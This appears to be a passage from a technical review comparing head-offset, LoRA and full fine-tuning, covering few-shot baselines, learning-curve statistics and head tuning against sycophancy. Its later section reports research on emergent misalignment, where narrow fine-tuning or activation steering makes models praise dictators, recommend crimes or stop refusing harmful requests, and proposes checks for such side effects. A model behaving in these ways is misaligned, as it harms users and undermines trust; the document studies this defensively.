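The LoRA baseline suits the small training sets at the top of the table better than the larger ones at the bottom. Oikarinen and colleagues fixed its rank at 1 because this made training more stable and reduced overfitting on small sets. With 100 examples, a higher rank might have done better, in which case LoRA would overtake AHR with fewer examples.

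### Few-shot prompting

A user with ten labelled examples can also put them in the prompt and train nothing. This is few-shot prompting, or in-context learning. The curves for LoFiT and JoLA have no such baseline, but Oikarinen and colleagues ran it. Averaging their results over the six tasks at ten examples gives:

| Model | Few-shot prompting | LoRA, rank 1 | AHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.5 | 55.7 | 63.7 |
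| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 70.2 | 81.8 |

AHR clearly beats prompting on the two weaker models. On each of the two stronger models, prompting does better on five of the six tasks, though often by less than a point. LoRA beats prompting only on GPT-2 XL, by about one point. These results favour trying prompting first with a current model and ten labelled examples.

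With 100 examples, the best method depends on the task. GPT-2 XL cannot fit that many into its prompt. On the other three models, prompting averages 83.3%, AHR 84.0% and LoRA 84.5%. On Jailbreak, prompting reaches about 97% with both Llama models, ahead of every fine-tuning method. On Emotion, prompting scores between 56% and 57% on all three models, while AHR scores 61% to 63% and LoRA 59% to 64%. Fine-tuning seems to help on tasks where adding more examples to the prompt no longer improves the score.

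Every fine-tuning method also used ten solved examples in each training input, and without those examples none beat few-shot prompting. The AHR curves therefore reflect both prompting and training, and someone who trains on one question at a time should expect lower scores. Long prompts require more computation on every request, about ten times as much for 100 examples as for ten.

### Plotting and reading a curve

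Training set size belongs on a logarithmic axis, because going from 10 to 20 examples usually matters about as much as going from 100 to 200. The plot also needs two horizontal lines, one for the model before fine-tuning and one for that same model with solved examples in its prompt. A method that barely beats the higher line may not be worth using.

The number of examples on the axis should include the labels used to choose settings. If the settings for LoFiT's CLUTRR curve came from the usual 450 validation questions, the point at 100 examples used 550 labels in total. For AHR, the total at 100 examples is 100 labels.

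Such a curve is usually used to compare accuracy at a given training size, but it also shows how many labels one method saves. With ten examples AHR averages 74.95%, and by interpolation between the published sizes, LoRA needs about 23 examples to match it. LoRA needs about 44 examples to match AHR's score at 30, and about 60 to match its score at 50. In this study AHR saves between 10 and 14 labels at each of these sizes. That matters a lot to someone who has ten examples of a new kind of attack and can't get more, but it matters little to someone who can label a dozen more texts in an hour.

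Each result also depends on which examples are in the training set. On Web with Llama-3.2-1B, AHR's mean over ten draws of ten examples has a spread of ±2.9. If that is a standard error, the standard deviation between single draws is about 9 points (2.9 × √10). The same calculation gives about 32 points for LoRA. With 100 examples, both fall to about 3. A user has only one training set, so a plot should show the individual runs as well as the mean.

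When accuracy falls as examples are added, this noise is usually the cause. LoRA's accuracy on SST2 with Llama-3.2-3B drops from 92.5% at 15 examples to 88.7% at 20, then rises to 93.0% at 30. The five extra examples are unlikely to have hurt accuracy, and a few bad draws would explain the drop.

Using the same draws for every method removes some of the noise, because an unlucky set of examples tends to hurt them all. Suppose single draws have a standard deviation σ for both methods, and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same draw. Over m draws, the standard error of the gap is

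σ √(2(1 − ρ)/m)

With ten draws of the training set and a standard deviation of 9 points across draws, the standard error of the difference between two methods' mean scores is 4.0 points if their scores are uncorrelated and 2.2 if the correlation is 0.7. Each larger training set should also contain the smaller ones, so that a rise along the curve reflects added examples and not a different sample.

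This is a problem for the LoFiT curves, where each point averages two runs. By the rule given earlier, two runs per method can reliably detect only gaps of about 2.8σ or more, which would be 14 points if σ on CLUTRR were 5 points. LoFiT's lead at the smallest training sizes may be real, but the experiment needs repeating with more draws.

### Sharing parameters across heads

HyRA is a variant of LoRA that shares trained parameters between heads. In *Hypernetwork-Driven Low-Rank Adaptation Across Attention Heads*, Diep, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary LoRA learns a separate part of its edit for each head, though many heads do similar things. HyRA instead trains one hypernetwork in each layer, a small network that generates the LoRA matrices for all the layer's heads, using a short trained vector for each head to tell them apart. Examples that help with one head can then improve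 the edits at others. After training, the user keeps the generated matrices and discards the hypernetwork.

Diep and colleagues support this with a theorem. They treat attention as a mixture of simple models and ask how many examples it takes to recover the true LoRA matrices to within an error ε. As ε shrinks, this number may grow exponentially if the matrices are separate, but it grows like 1/ε² or 1/ε⁴ if they are shared. However, the theorem is about recovering the matrices, and quite different matrices can produce nearly the same answers. It also compares linear, separate edits with nonlinear, shared ones, so the improvement may not come from sharing alone.

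Their experiment used LLaMA-7B and about 150,000 commonsense questions from eight datasets, with HyRA and LoRA both at rank 32. With all the data, HyRA averaged 76.6% accuracy and LoRA 74.1%. With 1% of the data, HyRA led by more than 20 points. HyRA trains slightly more parameters than LoRA, 0.28% of the model against 0.25%, so the parameter count can't explain its lead.

But 1% of this dataset is still about 1,500 examples, more than in any of the curves above. Diep and colleagues also kept the total amount of training constant, so at 1% the models saw each example a hundred times as often as they did with the full set. Methods prone to overfitting will do badly on that schedule, so the gap may reflect how well each method withstands many passes over the same examples as much as how many examples it needs. Yin and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, which risks training too little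 at small sizes. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided both problems by using validation to choose the number of steps at each size.

Another experiment by Diep and colleagues suggests a more modest advantage. On 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each, HyRA averaged 74.4% and LoRA 72.2%. Among the five methods that train only a small part of the model, accuracy rose with the number of trained parameters, from 67.6% for the method that trained 0.16% of the model to 74.4% for HyRA, which trained 0.47%. Full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter, was the least accurate at 65.6%.

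## Comparing with full fine-tuning

That last result comes from image classification. The papers that introduced head offsets give no such number for language tasks. Yin and colleagues (LoFiT) and Lai and colleagues (JoLA) report no full fine-tuning results. Oikarinen and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on some of their classification datasets but omit the numbers. They write that it did considerably worse than LoRA and their other baselines and took much more computation.

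Memory may be part of the reason for this gap, since full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B at full precision needs more than twice the memory of the graphics card used for LoFiT. The closest evidence on how offsets compare with full fine-tuning comes from two 2024 papers on related methods, which trained the weights inside a few selected heads.

### Tuning selected heads against sycophancy

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to its user. The researchers asked a question, then responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chat version of Llama 2-13B abandoned 1,941 of its 2,393 correct answers, about 81%.

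They used path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on the objection and on a version in which the user agrees, and recorded every head's output in both runs. Then they reran the objection, replacing one head's output with its output from the version in which the user agrees and holding all the other heads at their original values. That head's direct effect is the resulting change in the model's preference for starting its reply with "Apologies" over "Yes". Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable direct effect. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with averages, one head after another, the share of replies with an apology fell from 100% to 18%.

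They trained the query, key, value and output weights of the top-ranked heads and froze everything else. They chose 32 heads in Llama 2-7B, 64 in the 13B model and 192 in the 70B model, which is 3% to 4% of the heads in each. On the 7B model this trains 67.1 million weights. That is 1% of the total, but 16 times as many parameters as rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices, and over 5,000 times as many as 96 offsets. The training examples taught the model to stand by a correct answer and apologise for a wrong one.

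In the table, confidence is how often a model that answered correctly refuses to say it made a mistake, and truthfulness is how often it keeps its correct answer. The other columns show results for abilities the training did not target: commonsense reasoning (StrategyQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and writing code (HumanEval).

| Model | Weights trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
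|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | None | 1.4 | 21.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 |
| | All | 59.1 | 80.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| | 32 heads | 70.7 | 80.3 | 43.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 23.2 |
| | All | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| | 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 4.7 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| | All | 52.5 | 78.5 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 20.1 |
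| | 32 heads | 69.7 | 84.7 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-7B | None | 27.9 | 55.1 | 68.6 | 50.8 | 36.6 |
| | All | 56.7 | 81.6 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 37.8 |
| | 32 heads | 73.7 | 80.7 | 67.6 | 49.3 | 40.2 |

On the Llama and Mistral models, head tuning reduced sycophancy at least as much as full fine-tuning and did far less damage to the models' other abilities. The truthfulness column understates the difference because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. On Llama 2-13B, full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of first answers from 49.0% to 34.3%. After the objection, the fully fine-tuned model was right 32.1% of the time, barely more than the original model's 30.3%. The head-tuned model was right 47.6% of the time.

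The Qwen results suggest that head tuning's advantage may come from the higher learning rate used for full fine-tuning on other models. On Qwen, full fine-tuning did almost no harm to the other abilities and slightly beat head tuning on truthfulness. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. But they also used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 for full fine-tuning on Qwen-7B, a tenth of the rate they used on Llama 2-7B and Mistral. They chose the rates with a hyperparameter search, and if that search measured only sycophancy, it would not have favored a lower rate for doing less harm to other abilities. Nobody has shown that full fine-tuning of the Llama models at a tenth of the rate would do the same damage.

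Their other controls, all on Llama 2-13B, help to separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of training fewer weights:

| Weights trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 selected heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | not reported |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the selected heads only | 86.3 | 86.2 | 36.9 |
| All weights, then 98.7% of the changes undone | 60.4 | 84.3 | 26.9 |

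Tuning random heads gave more than four fifths of the gain from tuning selected heads on both sycophancy measures, similar to the result for offsets. Accuracy after the objection averaged 45.9% with random heads, 1.7 points lower than with selected heads. LoRA preserved GSM8K performance slightly better than head tuning did, and it doesn't require finding the heads. Much of head tuning's advantage over full fine-tuning may therefore come from restricting the training in some way, rather than from knowing which heads cause sycophancy.

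The last row shows that changing few weights is not enough to avoid most of the damage from full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues took the fully fine-tuned model, reset a random 98.7% of its weights to their original values and scaled up the remaining changes to compensate. The resulting model differed from the original model in only as many weights as the head-tuned model did, yet it kept nearly all the damage.

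Neither method taught the model to avoid flattering users in general. On separate survey questions that test whether a model agrees with its user's stated opinions, Llama 2-13B matched the user's view 83.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 80.7% after full fine-tuning and 81.3% after head tuning. The training examples used the same objection as the main test, along with paraphrases of it, so the large gains in the tables come from a task close to the training task.

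Head tuning processed 3.5 times as many examples per second as full fine-tuning on Llama 2-13B. But it ran for twice as many steps, so its training was about 1.7 times as fast overall.

### Tuning selected heads for arithmetic

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to maths. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions in which a meaningless word replaces "plus", and measured how much each head affects the score of the correct answer. In Llama 2-7B, the important heads are mostly in layers 12 to 17 and attend to the numbers or the operator. Disabling them in order of importance cut accuracy by around 70%, while disabling heads in random order changed it by less than 2%.

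They then trained 32 heads on pooled examples from four sets of maths problems and compared the result with full fine-tuning. They measured side effects with MMLU, an exam across many school and university subjects, and CSQA, a test of commonsense.

| Model | Weights trained | Maths, average of four sets | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | None | 36.3 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| | All | 49.2 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
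| | 32 heads | 50.9 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | None | 46.2 | 54.8 | 67.3 |
| | All | 62.4 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| | 32 heads | 64.1 | 55.0 | 67.2 |

Head tuning scored 1.7 points higher than full fine-tuning on maths in both models, though full fine-tuning did better on AddSub, one of the four sets. Full fine-tuning also lowered the general scores by about 5 points, while head tuning did not change them.

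The baseline is again open to doubt, because Zhang and colleagues gave full fine-tuning the same settings as head tuning, including the learning rate. One of their own experiments suggests that these settings hurt full fine-tuning. In Llama 2-7B, training the 32 heads together with every feed-forward network, about 65% of the model's weights, gave scores of 29.2 on GSM8K and 43.9 on MMLU. Full fine-tuning also trained the remaining third but scored only 24.6 and 40.5. Its lower scores are therefore more likely due to the training settings than to a lack of trainable weights.

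In the same experiment, training more feed-forward networks along with the heads steadily raised the maths score and lowered the general knowledge score. With the heads alone, the model scored 27.4 on GSM8K and 46.4 on MMLU. Adding three feed-forward networks gave 28.0 and 45.2, and adding all of them gave the 29.2 and 43.9 already mentioned. Going from 32 to 64 heads, however, brought no further gain on GSM8K.

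These results apply only partly to offsets. Both papers trained each head's query and key weights, so the head could learn to attend to different words, and its output could change in a different way for every prompt. An offset is a constant vector, so it can't do either. The papers are good evidence that it is enough to make changes like these in a few percent of the heads, but they don't show whether a constant vector at those heads would be enough.

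### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Far more studies have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, and their results depend on how the researchers set LoRA up. Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but later studies found that it did slightly worse. Alderete and colleagues cite one study of more than 100 tasks on a small T5 model, in which LoRA scored 1.96 points lower on average. They cite another, with 10 to 20 seeds per method, in which it scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

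The gap grew on harder material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) trained Llama 2-7B on code and mathematics. As Alderete and colleagues summarise it, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. At rank 256 it matched full fine-tuning, but only in instruction tuning. It helps explain this that capturing 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight changes took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA.

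In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. On datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA followed that curve at first and then fell behind, but higher ranks kept up for more steps.

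Rank and dataset size therefore have to be judged together. A higher rank lets the edit store more information from the training examples, so a rank-8 edit may have enough capacity for a few hundred examples but not for tens of thousands. Thinking Machines found that an overloaded LoRA kept learning, with no fixed floor on its loss, but learned less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

LoRA on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward networks alone, even with about the same number of parameters (on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.25 billion for attention at rank 256 and 0.24 billion for feed-forward at rank 128). Applying LoRA to both was no better than applying it to the feed-forward networks. The result by Dettmers and colleagues for the query and value matrices is consistent with these findings.

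Learning rates explain a good part of the remaining disagreement. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues found the same ratio in their prompt-safety classifier, where the best rates were 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also tolerated a poor choice better, still reaching 83.2% on validation data at five times the commonly used rate, where LoRA's accuracy collapsed. Using the same rate for both methods will therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Batch size can also skew the comparison. When Thinking Machines increased it, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's, regardless of rank.

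The output a model is trained to write can also change how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter decoder, a text-generating model, to write only a verdict of safe or unsafe, and full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.65 points. When the training examples also contained a one-sentence reason after the verdict, LoRA gained 4.0 points and the two methods were nearly equal, at 82.7% and 82.6%. Repeating a fixed sentence of the same length after every verdict brought no gain. Alderete and colleagues had expected the longer answer to widen LoRA's deficit. They did not tune the learning rates for this model, so part of LoRA's gain may reflect a weak verdict-only baseline.

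In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each attempt, Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. They attribute this to how little information the rewards contain. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries about one bit, so their training on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters in which to store them.

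### What LoRA forgets

LoRA has usually degraded a model's earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning has, but not in every setting. Biderman and colleagues scored those abilities after training, with higher scores meaning less forgetting. After instruction training on code, rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509 and full fine-tuning scored 0.414. Models trained with lower-rank LoRA forgot less, but after training on mathematics, rank-256 LoRA scored 0.567, close to the 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

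In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both were trained until they fit the new task equally well, so learning less can't be the only reason it forgets less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. The paper connects this to "intruder dimensions", new directions that LoRA adds to a weight matrix and that are almost at right angles to the important directions already there.

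Keeping old abilities is also different from handling new kinds of input in the trained task. Alderete and colleagues tested their classifiers on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts, many of them written to get round safety rules. With an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, full fine-tuning scored 69.6% and LoRA 63.8%. LoRA also flagged 37.9% of the harmless prompts that look alarming, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. These runs used the common learning rates, before the search that brought the two methods level on ordinary test data, so better tuning might shrink these gaps too.

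### Chaining the comparisons

The 2024 comparison found that offsets perform about as well as LoRA, and the best recent studies find that LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Together, these findings don't show that offsets match full fine-tuning, because "LoRA" refers to a different method in each.

| | Offsets against LoRA (Yin and colleagues) | LoRA against full (Thinking Machines) | LoRA against full (Alderete and colleagues) |
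|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and 13B | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | Ettin, 400 million parameters |
| Training examples | 134 to about 500 | About 10,000 and more | 29,095 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 1 to 512 | 16 |
| Matrices adapted | Query and value | Every weight matrix in the main runs | Every linear layer |
| Score | Exact match, multiple choice | Loss, or reward | Balanced accuracy |

Call the small LoRA that Yin and colleagues used LoRA₁ and the larger, fully tuned version LoRA₂. On any one task, with one model and one training set, the gap between offsets and full fine-tuning is

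offsets − full = (offsets − LoRA₁) + (LoRA₁ − LoRA₂) + (LoRA₂ − full)

Published studies estimate the first and last brackets, though on different tasks, models and amounts of data. They don't estimate the middle bracket, which is not necessarily small. On large datasets the middle bracket is probably negative, because LoRA₁ has the limited rank and attention-only placement that did worse in the Thinking Machines experiments. With a few hundred examples it may be zero or positive, because a LoRA on more matrices can overfit.

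Even if two good studies used the same LoRA, offsets could trail full fine-tuning by more than either study measured. If one study showed that offsets score within 2 points of LoRA (none has yet), and another showed that LoRA scores within 2 points of full fine-tuning, offsets could be 4 points behind full fine-tuning. That is more than the differences between methods that most of these papers report.

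The information-counting argument behind the reinforcement-learning result doesn't carry over to offsets either. A rank-1 LoRA has about ten parameters for each of those 320,000 bits, but offsets at 96 heads have only 12,288 parameters, so each would have to store about 26 bits. Offsets could still work, because many of the bits may be redundant, but the count is not evidence that they have enough capacity, as it is for rank-1 LoRA. Storage is much less likely to be the limit on a task like MQuAKE, which has 134 short answers.

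Which method does better therefore probably depends on the amount of data. With tens or a few hundred examples, offsets may well match or beat full fine-tuning. The remark by Oikarinen and colleagues suggests this, though AHR trains scalings, not offsets, and they give no numbers or settings. With tens of thousands of examples, especially with long answers, full fine-tuning should do better, since even low-rank LoRA falls behind it there and offsets are a much more restricted edit. Neither prediction has been tested directly.

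The methods could be compared directly on a small model. Llama-3.2-1B has 1.24 billion weights, and full fine-tuning at full precision takes about 20 gigabytes before activations, well within the memory of the 48-gigabyte card that Yin and colleagues used. The experiment would train offsets, the small LoRA, a LoRA on every linear layer and the whole model on the same training sets of about 100 to 10,000 examples. Each method would need its own learning-rate search, with the range for full fine-tuning centred about ten times lower than LoRA's. Also scoring the models on general tests such as GSM8K and MMLU would show whether full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate still does the damage that Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues reported.

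## Checking the model outside its training task

A general exam such as MMLU shows whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's other abilities, but not whether the trained behaviour carries over to related tasks or whether the model has learned unintended harmful behaviour. For example, tuning selected heads against sycophancy left Llama 2-13B's maths intact, but the model still agreed with its users' stated opinions almost as often as before.

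### Llama 2 after training on TruthfulQA

Yin and colleagues adapted the chat version of Llama 2-7B to TruthfulQA with four methods, then scored each version on three other datasets with no solved examples in the prompt. Two of these were TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. For both, they used multiple-choice versions that Li and colleagues had made for ITI.

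| Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | Average of the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 | 60.0 |
| ITI | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 | 56.9 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 57.9 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 58.8 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 | 60.5 |

LoFiT is the only method whose average did not fall. Yin and colleagues write that it preserved the model's abilities better than the other methods in all settings, but LoRA did half a point better on MMLU. That gap is too small to matter, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a score near 40% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. RED's loss of 4.9 points on MMLU and ITI's loss of 3.0 are much too large to come from the choice of questions.

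The choice of vector seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters changed. Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT generalises well because it changes so few parameters, but their own table is poor evidence for that. ITI also adds constant vectors to a few heads, and it reduced performance the most. LoRA trains 16 times as many parameters as RED but lost less performance on average.

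The gain in truthfulness hardly carried over to other question-answering tests. LoFiT raised the MC1 score on TruthfulQA by 20.8 points, but raised TriviaQA by only 0.2 and Natural Questions by 1.5. This is not surprising, because TruthfulQA concentrates on popular misconceptions, while the other two mostly test whether the model knows a fact.

For this test, Yin and colleagues used only one model and one training task, left out ReFT and full fine-tuning, and reported no error bars. All three sets are multiple choice, so they don't measure changes in how the model writes. On TruthfulQA itself, LoFiT made the base model's written answers less informative. The result may also not hold for newer models, since LoFiT's scores on Llama 3.1 were weak in the 2025 comparison.

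### Other learned head edits

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a similar test on AHR in 2026. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to recognise phishing addresses, then measured its accuracy on film reviews, news topics and emotions in tweets. The baseline was the original model with ten solved examples in its prompt. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

With ten training examples, every method except AHR lowered accuracy on phishing and on the other tasks. With 30, most methods improved on phishing but lost some accuracy on the other tasks, while AHR slightly improved on those too. A likely reason is that AHR strengthened the two heads that help with all of these tasks.

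The three other tasks also involve sorting short texts into categories, with solved examples in the prompt, so the result is good evidence that AHR carries over between similar tasks but little evidence about maths or writing. AHR also trains scalings, and an offset at the same heads might behave differently. In their main experiments on JoLA, Lai and colleagues score each method only on the task it was trained for, so JoLA's lead in accuracy doesn't show whether it has side effects.

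### Misbehaviour after narrow training

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

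A smaller adapter is not necessarily safer. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA at four ranks. They asked each model the eight questions, none of which mentions code, and collected 800 answers.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, % of all answers | Misaligned, % of coherent prose answers | Insecure code, % |
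|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The rank-1 adapter produced the most misaligned answers, although it learned the trained behaviour no better than the others. In a separate experiment on the same data with four seeds, 0.3% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning, compared with 3.4% after rank-32 LoRA.

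This pattern depends on the model and the data. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers. Small adapters can therefore cause broad misbehaviour, but they do not always cause more of it than full fine-tuning.

A rank-1 adapter can also be larger than its name suggests. If it covers every linear layer, as Drake and Eberstadt's other adapters do, it trains about 8.4 million parameters, while offsets at 96 heads of the same model would have 12,288. The evidence for adapters as small as the offsets is less direct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, one of them *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, for the finding that a single rank-1 adapter is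 enough to cause emergent misalignment. On one square matrix of width 5,120, such an adapter has 10,240 parameters, slightly fewer than the 96 offsets.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on constant vectors in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and those of the original model on the same prompts. They then added three times this average to the original model's residual stream. The original model then gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, where it had previously given almost none.

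Those benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the result mainly shows that the model stopped refusing. Misbehaving on innocent questions, as GPT-4o did, is a different failure. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened refusals, so some of the effect may come from the size of the vector rather than its direction. Korznikov and colleagues found little spread between domains. By contrast, Dunefsky and Cohan optimised vectors to make a model write vulnerable code, and those vectors also made it give harmful replies to unrelated open questions. Their method is closer to training offsets, though it does not act on heads.

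Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's safety too. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 versions of four models, all fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. LoRA and (IA)³ were generally safer than two methods that train only a few vectors placed before the input. Safety also depended on the base model, staying fairly stable in Llama and falling most in Gemma. A decline in a single category, such as adult content, often didn't show in the overall score.

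### Why a small edit can act broadly

Let c again be the constant vector that a layer's offsets add up to, and let b(x) measure some behaviour on prompt x, such as how much more probable a harmful reply is than a harmless one. Let g(x) be the gradient of b with respect to the residual stream where c enters. For a small c, the behaviour changes by about

g(x) · c

and its average change over all prompts is ḡ · c, where ḡ is the average of g(x). The number of parameters limits which vectors c training can reach, but it doesn't appear in either expression. If c has a large component along ḡ, the behaviour changes on every topic, even if c came from training a single head.

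Narrow training data does not prevent c from affecting other prompts, because the loss measures its effect only on the training prompts. LoRA's edit could in principle stay close to zero on unrelated prompts, but training on narrow data does not push it toward zero there either.

Nadaf found evidence that such shared directions exist before any fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations were similar in four unrelated domains, including code and medicine. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut the misaligned share from 27.7% to 0.0%, but the model also failed to learn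 the narrow behaviour. The study covers only one model and needs repeating on others.

Drake and Eberstadt use a similar idea to explain why low ranks did worse. A rank-1 adapter has little room to learn when and how to write insecure code, so training strengthens an existing "bad character" direction that makes such code more likely. In their measurements, LoRA's weight changes lay along this direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, against 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. If they are right, offsets could be especially prone to the problem, because an offset is applied even when the prompt has nothing to do with code. They did not test offsets.

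Suppressing the direction does not reliably reduce misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from it while training the model on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%.

### A procedure for checking

A user can combine the controls from these studies into one check:

1. **Keep two comparisons.** Score the original model on every test, along with a control. Domingues and colleagues train their control on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. For head offsets, a cheap extra control is to replace each trained vector with a random one of the same length. If the random vectors do as much damage, the size of the push is probably to blame.
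2. **Test related tasks.** Use at least two sets that call for the trained behaviour on new topics and in a new form. After training against sycophancy, for example, test opinions as well as objections to a correct answer.
3. **Test other abilities.** Domingues and colleagues use ARC-Challenge for knowledge, GSM8K for maths and IFEval for following instructions. Leave out any set that overlaps with the training task.
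4. **Look for unwanted behaviour.** Include both harmful requests and ordinary open questions, from outside the training domain. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and drop any with fewer than 100 suitable test items.
5. **Vary the answer format.** Use multiple choice, short exact answers and written replies of several paragraphs. Count refusals, incoherent replies and replies in the wrong form separately.
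6. **Train several times.** Repeat the training with at least three seeds, and more if the results differ widely.

The eight questions from the original study are not enough for the fourth step. Across 104 fine-tuned models, Domingues and colleagues found that two models with the same score on those questions often misbehaved in different ways. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, yet had become more discriminatory. All 104 adapters used LoRA at rank 32, but the average change in behaviour ranged from almost nothing in one base model to more than half of the possible increase in another. A good result on one base model therefore doesn't show that the same training data is safe for a different one.

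Answer format can also distort the rate of misaligned answers. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% at rank 1 to 12% at rank 64, because the models increasingly answered ordinary questions with code. Counting misaligned answers as a share of all answers then understates how often the prose answers are misaligned. A model trained to output a label may have the same problem, and asking it an open question shows whether it still writes sentences.

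McNemar's test can compare the fine-tuned model with the original on tests of ability. If 100 of 1,000 answers switched between right and wrong, a net change in accuracy of less than two points could easily be chance. Domingues and colleagues flag a model when its ability score drops by more than five points and it becomes more misaligned, because its bad answers may then reflect lost ability. The user should set a limit for acceptable damage before the test, and five points is not a sensible choice.

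Even if a model gives no harmful answers in n independent trials, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. Answers to the same question are not independent trials, so Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

Results also vary between training runs. Over four seeds, Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code raised misalignment by 3.3 points more than secure code did, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 6.3. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their intervals cover only the choice of test items. A user should treat a side effect as real if it clearly exceeds the variation between seeds and doesn't also appear in the control. If a language model scores the answers, the user should also read a sample of them. Drake and Eberstadt checked 100 themselves and agreed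 with their judge on every one.

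## Recognising when a small head budget is too small

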